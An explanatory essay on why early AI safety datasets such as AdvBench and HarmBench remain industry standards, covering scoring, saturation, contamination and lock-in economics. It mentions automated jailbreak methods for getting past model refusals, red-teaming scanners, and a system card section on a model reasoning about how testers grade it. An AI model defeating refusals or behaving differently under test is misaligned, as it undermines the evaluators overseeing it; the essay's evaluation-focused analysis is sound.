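# Why early AI safety datasets remain industry standards after they stop being informative

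## Safety datasets and what their scores are meant to show

A language model is a program that continues or answers text a user gives it, and developers train most public models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A safety dataset is a fixed collection of prompts (the inputs a user would type) that researchers send to a model to measure how often it produces harmful text. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of open safety datasets, lists 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024. Only nine appeared by the end of 2020. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 sped up publication, and 102 of the 144 date from 2023 and 2024.

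The term "early datasets" covers the sets of safety prompts that researchers made public from 2020 to early 2024, chiefly RealToxicityPrompts, TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, Anthropic's red-team data, AdvBench, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. They began as research tools, but their scores now appear in model catalogues, test kits, safety indexes and sales material. Critics say that many of the datasets no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

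### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. In safety work, the rule needs a judge and a metric. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and the metric turns those decisions into a number.

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a system fulfils, so lower is safer. Suppose an examiner sends a model 520 harmful prompts and the judge marks 26 of the answers as harmful. The attack success rate is 26 divided by 520, or 5%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give a formal definition, which for a set of varied requests comes to

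ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt xᵢ, and yᵢ is the harmful behaviour that the prompt is after. The judge c returns 1 if the answer carries out that behaviour and 0 if it does not. In the example the ones add up to 26. Despite the word "attack", people also use the metric for plain requests with no trick in them.

Many reports give the refusal rate instead, the share of requests that a system declines to answer. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to help without refusing. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), for example, found replies that merely repeated the prompt or made no sense. A high refusal rate is also not good behaviour in itself, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk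 and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 safe prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a suite of five safety benchmarks from Stanford University, gives the example of a safe request from a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping running software.

A safety score depends partly on who or what judges the answers. Vidgen and colleagues had three trained people label 3,000 answers, and all three agreed on 92% of them. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so they also tested five automated judges against the human labels. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched the labels 72% of the time, and the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 with an instruction written for the task, matched them 89% of the time. When Kaiyom and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet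 as a judge, it graded only about 73% of the answers in their hardest trial because it often refused to handle harmful text. A judge's mistakes directly affect the score. If the judge in the example above wrongly flagged 2% of the 494 harmless answers, the attack success rate would rise from 5% to about 7% with no change in the model.

Scores are also subject to sampling error. With 26 harmful answers out of 520, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 7%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts. With 75 harmful answers out of 150, the interval would run from about 42% to 58%. These intervals apply only to new prompts of the same kind, and real users' prompts may be of a different kind.

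A score therefore depends on the whole test procedure, not just the dataset. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, part of a Stanford catalogue of benchmark results, shows how much two procedures with the same name can differ. The original HarmBench evaluation combines each harmful request with 16 attack methods and uses its own judge. The HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests unmodified and uses a different judge. Two vendors could both quote a "HarmBench score" from tests of very different difficulty.

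### The early datasets in order of release

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues) in September 2020, before today's kind of chatbot existed. The dataset holds 100,000 sentence openings from web text. Models at the time simply continued a text, and the researchers wanted to know how easily such models would start producing rude or hateful language. Five models each continued every opening many times, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. Even from harmless openings, the models had a 44% to 60% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

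In September 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans, from the University of Oxford and OpenAI, released *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for example about what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. They worried that a model trained to imitate human writing would imitate human mistakes too. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. They therefore also scored how informative each answer was.

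*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, March 2022) was designed to improve hate-speech detectors, not to test chatbots. Existing detectors tended to flag any mention of a minority group and to miss hatred expressed without slurs. The team used a language model to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and showed that further training on these statements improved detectors' performance on human-written text.

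In the same year, the AI company Anthropic published its red-team data. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. Kaiyom and colleagues count 38,961 such attempts in the dataset. Röttger and colleagues, in their SafetyPrompts review, list it among the few datasets in which crowdworkers talked with a model fairly naturally. Anthropic intended the dataset to cover many kinds of harm.

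AdvBench, by contrast, began as test material for an attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in July 2023 along with an automated method for getting past a model's refusals. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. They tested the method on AdvBench's 520 prompts, which cover malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, presented the work as the discovery of a weakness that developers would need to fix. The researchers did not design AdvBench as a certification test. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that safety-trained models already refused the plain prompts at rates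 near 100%, and that numerous later studies nevertheless reused the set as a refusal benchmark. Near-total refusal was an advantage in the original experiment, because a method for defeating refusals can only show its effect on requests that models otherwise refuse.

SimpleSafetyTests (November 2023) is meant to test models, but only as a quick first check for critical weaknesses. Vidgen and colleagues at Patronus AI, the University of Oxford and Bocconi University wrote 100 blunt prompts in five areas of severe harm, including suicide, fraud and child abuse, and ran them on 15 models. Without added safety instructions, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, GPT-4 and Falcon gave one each, and Dolly v2 answered 69 of the 100 unsafely. In the team's view, a result with no unsafe answers shows only that the test found no risk.

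HarmBench, the last of the group, appeared in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming, so nobody could tell which method or defence worked best. Under the older scoring methods, changing the maximum length of the model's answer could by itself shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench provides a common procedure and 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that also involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences. Its 200 "standard" behaviours follow the pattern of older collections such as AdvBench. Such borrowing soon became normal, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts count took some or all of their items from earlier ones.

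### Two meanings of "informative"

People who argue over whether these datasets are still informative often mean different things by "informative". A score can be informative because it shows which of two models or defences does better, or because it changes what a reasonable person believes about harm once real customers use the system.

A score may help identify an unsafe model without helping to rank the leading ones, and the reverse is also possible. If every leading model refuses all 100 prompts in a set, their scores cannot be used to rank them, but a buyer would still want to know if a new model answered 60 of the prompts. Another test might consistently rank ten models in the same order on a quality that has little to do with how much damage they cause.

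An example illustrates the second meaning. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is too dangerous to deploy, and that 95% of acceptable systems and 90% of dangerous ones pass a given test. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 19%, while a failure raises it to 33%. The buyer learns little from a pass because dangerous systems pass almost as often as acceptable ones. A pass is more informative when the difference between those rates is larger, but the buyer can't infer that difference from a high score alone.

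Safety scores also leave out information needed to estimate harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-fail rate, which ignores how severe a failure is and how often real users make such requests. When the paper combined failure rates with estimates of how common the requests are, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

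### How a test loses information, or never has it

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum, and to each other, that it cannot rank them. The AIMS catalogue marks *SimpleSafetyTests* and HELM Safety's version of HarmBench as saturated. Saturation mainly affects ranking, and a saturated test may still expose a careless developer.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers gather training text from the open web, where public prompt sets are posted. A contaminated model may have learnt to refuse those particular wordings while still answering the same request in other words. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning a system on HarmBench's test items or on items with the same meaning, but such a rule depends on people following it.

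Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. A test can lose validity even if its items stay the same, because the systems it tests change. The SafetyPrompts review by Röttger and colleagues makes this criticism of RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. It argues that their sentence-completion format no longer resembles how people use chat models, which they now give questions and instructions.

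A test can decay in this way only if it was once strong. TruthfulQA was, since the best model scored 36 percentage points below the human at its release. AdvBench without any attack method was weak as a refusal test from the start, because the safety-trained models of 2023 already refused nearly all of it. SimpleSafetyTests was partly strong, with scores that spread over 69 points across 15 models, but it could not rank the four that scored 0% or 1%. An explanation therefore has to cover both why people kept using tests that had decayed and why they adopted plain AdvBench as a refusal test in the first place.

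### The question and the four positions

Two ideas from economics, path dependence and lock-in, recur in the debate. Path dependence means that early events shape which option people use later, even when better options exist. An example is a laboratory that reports AdvBench scores because the previous paper did, whatever it thinks of the prompts. Lock-in means that no user gains by switching alone, though all might gain by switching together. If one company moved to a better test by itself, nobody could compare its score with its competitors' scores.

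There are several explanations for why early datasets remain standard in industry even though many of them give their users little information. One is that researchers and developers need to compare new results with old ones, which is harder if the test changes. Another is that buyers and auditors need evidence they can put in a file, and a familiar number meets that need whether or not it is informative. A less charitable explanation is that sellers prefer tests they can pass. Others argue instead that keeping the old tests is reasonable, because they are cheap to run, allow comparison over time and still catch systems that fail at the basics.

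## Where the early datasets are used today

The early datasets are widely used in only some parts of the industry. Model catalogues and public safety indexes rely on them heavily, and testing tools include some of them among many other tests. Singapore's official test guidance leaves them off its main list, and the safety results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 rest largely on other material. HarmBench has the strongest commercial position of the seven, while AdvBench is far more prominent in research than in material customers see.

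These uses also differ in how much they commit the user. Citing a dataset commits a researcher to very little. A toolmaker who bundles it makes it easy to run, but customers may never select it. An organisation that publishes scores invites people to act on them, and if a government required a dataset, companies would have to use it.

### Citations in research

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), by two researchers at the data company Labelbox, reports that more than 5,700 papers on Google Scholar cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. This is the largest figure for the datasets' influence. The paper's examples of derivatives are StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench, all from 2024.

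That figure overstates how often researchers run the prompts. AdvBench has no paper of its own, so the total includes papers that cite Zou and colleagues for their attack method and may not have used the 520 prompts. It also includes critical papers, such as one in which Golchin and Wetter argue that both datasets are unrealistic. But the count leaves out papers that cite only the older datasets, such as RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA.

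Developers also don't necessarily use heavily cited datasets. Kaiyom and colleagues cite an early version of the SafetyPrompts review, which found that researchers had published more than 100 safety benchmarks by March 2024, but evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboard

Microsoft Foundry, a service companies use to choose and run AI models, has ranked the models in its catalogue by safety since June 2025. Microsoft uses HarmBench as a stand-in for overall model safety. Five narrower leaderboards accompany the main ranking. Three cover different parts of HarmBench, one uses ToxiGen, and one uses WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test of dangerous knowledge.

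Microsoft aims the rankings at engineers and at people who have to justify a choice of model. Liu (2025) announced them in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, naming developers, compliance teams and "AI governance stakeholders" as the audience. Liu recommends the main ranking especially for regulated or high-risk fields such as healthcare, education and financial services. A companion chart plots safety against quality, so customers can set a minimum level of safety and pick the most capable model above it. A Microsoft training module, *Select models using benchmarks*, also teaches customers to read the scores before they deploy a model.

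Microsoft bases its main ranking on a mild test. It sends HarmBench's prompts as plain requests, with no attack method, and scores the answers with HarmBench's evaluators. Yet it tells readers that a lower attack success rate means "better robustness against attacks". It also switches off Foundry's guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A customer who keeps the filters on would run a better-protected system than the one Microsoft scored, but some of that customer's users might try harder than Microsoft did to get harmful answers. These differences have opposite effects on the customer's risk, and the score doesn't show which is larger.

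Microsoft uses ToxiGen to test whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones, which is close to the dataset's original purpose. It uses WMDP to test what a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber threats, and treats a high score as worse for safety. Used this way, neither dataset measures how a model responds to a harmful request. A model that recognises hate speech may still write it when asked, and one that knows about these threats might refuse to share what it knows. The catalogue also lists a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA under "groundedness".

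Microsoft acknowledges the weaknesses of such tests. Liu wrote that most open safety benchmarks are saturated or poorly matched to the risk, and the April 2026 documentation includes a similar warning about "many" benchmarks. Yet Liu also described the chosen tests as "industry-standard public benchmarks", and the training module presents benchmarks as "objective, measurable data" without any warning about saturation.

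Microsoft seems more willing to replace its tests of general ability than its safety datasets. In the training module, the quality index includes MATH and HumanEval+, two older tests of mathematics and programming. In the April 2026 documentation, it includes neither, but does include FrontierScience, which tests scientific reasoning, and a test of how well models choose software tools. The safety datasets in April 2026 were the same three as at the launch ten months earlier.

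### HELM Safety and the index that borrows its scores

Other organisations now use scores from Stanford's HELM Safety. Kaiyom and colleagues created it because developers who reported safety results each used a narrow selection of tests, so outsiders could not compare their models. HELM Safety runs the same five tests on every model, and its first version covered 24.

The five are HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic's red-team data, XSTest and BBQ, all from the same period. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one of them, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of an explosion, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Nothing in the text shows who did, so the right answer is "I don't know".

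Kaiyom and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests as a lower bound, because its requests are so obviously harmful that any model should refuse them. They chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals) work, but the main leaderboard uses the 321 HarmBench prompts without jailbreaks. The overall score is an unweighted average of the five results, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests count for as much as the whole of BBQ, and the early datasets carry three-fifths of the weight.

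The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, uses these results as one indicator in its safety index, which grades AI companies. The institute took its figures on 3 November 2025 from version 1.16.0 of HELM Safety, which still had the same five tests. Models from six companies averaged between 0.84 and 0.98 out of 1. Two other companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no score because Stanford had not evaluated their models.

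HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests entered the institute's index as part of the Stanford score, so the institute did not need to select them. The Stanford team's choice of datasets in 2024 therefore shaped the institute's comparison of companies a year later, a simple case of path dependence. A change at Stanford could also remove the early datasets from the index without any decision by the institute.

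### Datasets bundled with testing tools

Companies that test their own applications often use an open-source scanner, a program that sends a system many test prompts and flags the bad answers. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) puts Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT first on its short list. All three have had new releases since the start of September 2026, so any old datasets in them are part of software that is still actively developed.

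The current version of garak on 5 December 2026 was 0.18.0. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, which are small programs that each try to provoke a particular failure. One group of probes is named after RealToxicityPrompts. By default, garak runs every active probe, but it also includes inactive ones that users have to select themselves. An ordinary scan therefore may not use every dataset in the package.

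NVIDIA also builds garak into another tool, NeMo Auditor. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* include a RealToxicityPrompts probe called RTPBlank. The name suggests that the probe sends an empty prompt instead of one of the dataset's sentence openings. If so, the sample scan would use little of the original data. Another probe in the same settings replays stored text from GCG, the attack that Zou and colleagues published with AdvBench.

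PyRIT, a framework for red teams that write their own tests, offers many more datasets. The May 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* lists 65, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. Users can load particular datasets or all of them, so the early ones are easy to use but are not the default.

SimpleSafetyTests was released in 2023 but added to PyRIT only recently. It was not among the roughly 40 entries in Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* in December 2025. Somebody had to do the work of adding it, so habit alone can't explain its inclusion. But the maintainers added more than 20 other datasets in the five months after December, which looks more like broad collecting than a judgement that SimpleSafetyTests is especially good.

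Promptfoo depends less on fixed datasets. Its *Red Team Plugins* page listed 157 test modules in June 2026, and only 11 of them drew on research datasets. HarmBench was the only early dataset among these, while AdvBench, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, TruthfulQA, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic's red-team data were absent. Most of the other modules generate new prompts to suit the application under test, on subjects such as database attacks, drug dosages and housing discrimination. HarmBench may have influenced these modules too, since six of its seven harm categories closely match the names of Promptfoo modules, but the match could equally reflect a common view of which harms matter.

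Promptfoo's *Evaluating LLM safety with HarmBench* recommends combining HarmBench, a static dataset, with tests that generate new cases. The guide shows how to run HarmBench on a whole application, including its instructions and filters, whereas Foundry's scores cover only the model.

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, and its developer guide *Red teaming* recommends the tool for open-source testing. OpenAI therefore offers its customers a tool that includes a HarmBench test, regardless of what it uses to test its own models.

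### Singapore's official test kit

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is detailed testing advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. It draws on a pilot with over 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. All of its tests are voluntary, including those it recommends most strongly.

None of the early datasets is on IMDA's list of core benchmarks. For harmful content in a Western setting, IMDA recommends AILuminate, a newer benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that has 24,000 prompts, 1,200 of them public. For attacks, it suggests PINT, CyberSecEval 4, BIPIA and an AILuminate jailbreak test that MLCommons had not yet finished. IMDA also tells users to check whether better benchmarks have appeared since January 2026.

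Some early datasets have a minor role elsewhere in the kit. IMDA mentions ToxiGen as an extra option for companies that are particularly worried about stereotypes and prejudice. AdvBench is one of several "design references" that testers can adapt or use for ideas when they write their own attacks. This is a sensible use, since AdvBench can still serve as a list of harmful goals even though it tests refusals poorly.

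One of IMDA's case studies shows how companies might combine public and custom tests. The testing firm Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. Advai began with public material, including 300 samples from PINT and 100 prompts from BIPIA, for a quick first impression. It then tried 386 prompts that people had written specifically for CheckMate. IMDA concluded that the tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses unique to the service.

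The software that accompanies the kit has changed more slowly. IMDA is gradually making its recommended tests available in Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation. In February 2026, the foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* still described a version of the kit with four risks, although version 1.0 has five. The cookbooks' bundle of tests for undesirable content contained both RealToxicityPrompts and AILuminate.

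RealToxicityPrompts supplies 198,884 of that bundle's 199,843 prompts, about 99.5%, which is roughly twice as many as the original dataset contains. Moonshot grades each test separately, so the older dataset doesn't outweigh the AILuminate results. Still, a company that ran the complete bundle would use nearly all its queries on a test that IMDA leaves out of its core list.

### Developers' own safety reports

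The early datasets appear least often in system cards, the reports that leading developers publish about their own models. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 has sections on harmful requests in a single message, harmful requests over a longer conversation, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and elections. BBQ is the only public dataset named in the headings of its harmlessness chapter. Those headings don't mention even Anthropic's own red-team data from 2022, which still supplies a fifth of the HELM Safety average. Anthropic may still use some public prompts within its own tests, since the headings don't show where every prompt came from.

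Those tests can still show that a new model does worse than others. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A test on which every new model scored perfectly could not have detected this difference. The disadvantage of a company's private tests is that a buyer can't run them on a competitor's model, whereas anyone can run HarmBench.

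OpenAI also uses its own material to compare models. It found GPT-6 Astra safer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests drawn from real use of its products and from human red teaming. It also studies safety problems that a list of harmful prompts can't measure. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on whether the model reasons about how testers will grade it.

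OpenAI was still using a public test derived from the early datasets in February 2026, if a copy of its safety evaluations page hosted on an outside website is accurate. The page describes StrongREJECT as one of two jailbreak tests, and Golchin and Wetter count StrongREJECT among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench.

Catalogues and indexes cover models from many companies, so their publishers need a test they can run on all of them. A developer comparing its new model with its last one can use private prompts. A customer may therefore see a HarmBench score beside a model whose developer reports quite different tests.

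### Uses by dataset

| Dataset | User | Depth of use | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | AI Verify Foundation, Moonshot | Shipped in a recommended test bundle | February 2026 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | NVIDIA, garak 0.18.0 | Shipped as a group of probes | 5 December 2026 |
| TruthfulQA | Microsoft, Foundry | Published score, under "groundedness" | April 2026 |
| ToxiGen | Microsoft, Foundry | Published score for detecting hate speech | April 2026 |
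| ToxiGen | IMDA, Starter Kit | Optional extra in voluntary guidance | January 2026 |
| Anthropic's red-team data | Future of Life Institute, safety index | Published score, taken from HELM Safety | 3 November 2025 |
| AdvBench | Researchers | Cited, with HarmBench and derivatives, in over 5,700 papers | 2026 |
| AdvBench | Microsoft, PyRIT | Shipped, loaded on request | May 2026 |
| AdvBench | IMDA, Starter Kit | Source of ideas for custom tests | January 2026 |
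| SimpleSafetyTests | Future of Life Institute, safety index | Published score, taken from HELM Safety | 3 November 2025 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Microsoft, PyRIT | Shipped, loaded on request | May 2026 |
| HarmBench | Microsoft, Foundry | Published score, basis of the main safety ranking | April 2026 |
| HarmBench | Future of Life Institute, safety index | Published score, taken from HELM Safety | 3 November 2025 |
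| HarmBench | Microsoft, PyRIT | Shipped, loaded on request | May 2026 |
| HarmBench | Promptfoo | Shipped as one of 157 test modules | June 2026 |
| No early dataset | IMDA, core benchmark list | Newer public tests instead | January 2026 |
| No early dataset in the headings | Anthropic, harmlessness chapter of system card | Mostly its own tests, plus BBQ | June 2026 |

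## First explanation: comparison with past results makes switching costly

According to the first explanation, the early datasets persist because of lock-in: anyone who switches alone to a better dataset can no longer compare their scores with everyone else's. Economists developed this argument in the 1980s, using the typewriter keyboard as their main example.

### Typewriters and early leads

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still had the letter layout of early typewriters. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of his machine between 1867 and 1873 so that its typebars would jam less often. Later designs avoided the jams in other ways, and the rival "Ideal" keyboard had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY also had only a small head start, with around 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the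 1880s. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

David's explanation is touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers needed typists who knew the layout of their machines, and people learning to type wanted a layout that many employers had, so QWERTY became more useful as more machines were sold and more typists learned it. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so Remington's rivals adopted QWERTY. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the more efficient Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched to it.

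Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people use them. Someone who naturally prefers B gets

a + s·n(A) from choosing A, or b + s·n(B) from choosing B

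where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value that each of them adds. This person will choose A anyway once A's lead is greater than (b − a)/s. If B is worth 2 more to them and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, a lead of more than 20 is enough. From then on everybody chooses A. If the other half prefer A just as strongly, an early lead of ten adopters, which could be pure luck, gives A about three chances in four of winning. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that the winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

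### A worked example

Suppose 101 laboratories report results on the same old dataset. The old dataset is worth 6 to each of them in itself, and a new one would be worth 10. Each laboratory also gains 0.1 for every other laboratory that uses the same dataset, because it can compare their results with its own. A laboratory that stays with the others gets 6 + (100 × 0.1) = 16. If it switches alone, it gets 10. If they all switch together, each gets 10 + (100 × 0.1) = 20. They would all be better off on the new dataset, but none of them gains by switching alone.

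If k others have already moved, a laboratory gets 10 + 0.1k by joining them and 16 − 0.1k by staying. Moving is better only when k is more than 30. The first laboratory to move loses 6, the second 5.8, and so on. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) describes this problem in markets where a transition has to be gradual. Early adopters are disproportionately harmed by being incompatible with everyone else, which can produce "excess inertia". Conversely, a new standard may spread too readily because its adopters ignore the effect on people still using the old one.

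A single laboratory would switch without coordination only if the new dataset were worth more than 16 in itself, over two and a half times as much as the old one. A moderately better dataset could therefore fail to replace the old one even if everyone agreed it was better.

### How old safety results hold users in place

Researchers who publish a new attack or defence have to show that it improves on earlier ones, and many of the earlier papers report results on AdvBench or HarmBench. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), a study of datasets across machine learning, argues that researchers have an incentive to reuse recognisable benchmarks because this gives their work legitimacy. Even if reviewers don't insist on a particular dataset, researchers have this incentive when they expect an unfamiliar one to raise questions. According to Beyer and colleagues, even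 well-funded laboratories with large private test sets rely on public ones to compare their results with the academic literature.

The old datasets are even easier to use because some testing tools already include them. People who track scores over time have another reason to keep using them, because scores from a new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Anyone compiling an index to show whether a company's models have become safer since 2023 would need to run the new test on the 2023 models, which the company may have changed or withdrawn.

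New datasets also reuse old prompts. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) contains 313 prompts, of which 70% were new and about 10% came from AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) takes 18 of its 100 harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and the other 55 are new. Reuse keeps some early prompts in circulation, but it doesn't make old and new scores comparable. JailbreakBench labels each behaviour with its source, so a researcher could score the 18 from AdvBench separately, but with so few prompts, a single answer would change the result by almost 6 percentage points.

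The early uptake of JailbreakBench suggests that the barrier to adopting a new dataset is not very high. Within two months of its first release, other researchers were using its prompts, its judge or its stored attacks, and Chao and colleagues say the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 was one of the users. But researchers can adopt a new dataset without dropping an old one.

### How concentrated dataset use is

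Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning research, and grouped them into 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. The score ranges from 0, when researchers use all the datasets equally, to 1, when they use only one. The median task scored 0.60 in 2020. With the paper's correction for small samples, five datasets would produce that score if they had 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 of every 100 uses. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the score had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

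*DataFinder* (2023), a paper on recommending datasets to researchers, found a similar pattern. In every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets.

Such figures fit the lock-in account but don't establish it, because use would also be concentrated if researchers independently chose the best dataset for the job. Koch and colleagues' data also predate most of the early safety datasets. Concentration rose less in language tasks than elsewhere, and only some statistical models showed any rise in those tasks. The closest figure for safety is the SafetyPrompts count, which found 12 of more than 100 benchmarks in use.

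### Whether the result is an avoidable mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this way of thinking, challenged David's history of the keyboard in 1990, and others have since doubted it too. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. If Kay is right, the standard example of a bad technology surviving is mistaken, although Arthur's model could still apply to other cases.

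Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, make a more general objection. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, for example because the options were equally good.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be a poor one, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people know of a better option, and could reach it at a cost lower than the benefit, but they fail to do so.

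Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it requires unusual conditions. Someone has to know that the other option is better and yet fail to profit from organising the switch. In an example they take from Arthur, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B is better once enough people use it. If A and B were building sites and 100 firms were expected to come, the owner of site B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, while the owner of site A could spend only 1,450. Site B should therefore win, even though it is worth less to the first firm.

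Their account of home video recorders supports this view. Sony's Beta format had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS was outselling it within months of going on sale there in the summer of 1977. VHS machines could record for four hours, twice as long as Beta, and buyers wanted the longer recording time.

Which degree best describes an early safety dataset depends on how people use it. A researcher who needs a list of harmful goals to test a new attack may lose little by using the one in AdvBench, so that choice is close to the first degree. RealToxicityPrompts fits the second degree, at least at first, because researchers in 2020 could hardly have known how people would later use chatbots.

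Using AdvBench to test refusals has looked more like an avoidable mistake since February 2024, when Souly and colleagues pointed out that 24 of its 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions and published a free alternative. Better scoring methods were also available. Chao and colleagues compared six scoring methods with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 answers. The rule that Zou and colleagues had used, which searches an answer for set phrases, agreed with the experts 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Meta's Llama 3 model with suitable instructions.

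For this to count as third degree, somebody must also be able to organise the switch at a reasonable cost. Unlike in the building-site example, there is no owner here who could profit from the change. The datasets are free, so the creators of a better one can't pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. This makes an avoidable mistake more likely to last in academic research, where thousands of authors choose separately.

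Catalogues and leaderboards don't have the same difficulty. Microsoft scores the models in Foundry itself, so it could run a new test on all of them at once, and Stanford could do the same with HELM Safety. Users could still compare the current models with one another and would lose only the comparison with older scores. That loss apparently didn't stop Microsoft from changing its tests of general ability. Lock-in among many separate users therefore doesn't explain well why these two products still use the old datasets.

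### The objection that free datasets cost nothing to swap

One objection is that switching datasets has almost no switching costs. A typist has to retrain to use a new keyboard, but anyone can download a new set of prompts for free. Running the prompts can also be cheap. Souly and colleagues could try a dozen jailbreaks on all of StrongREJECT in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

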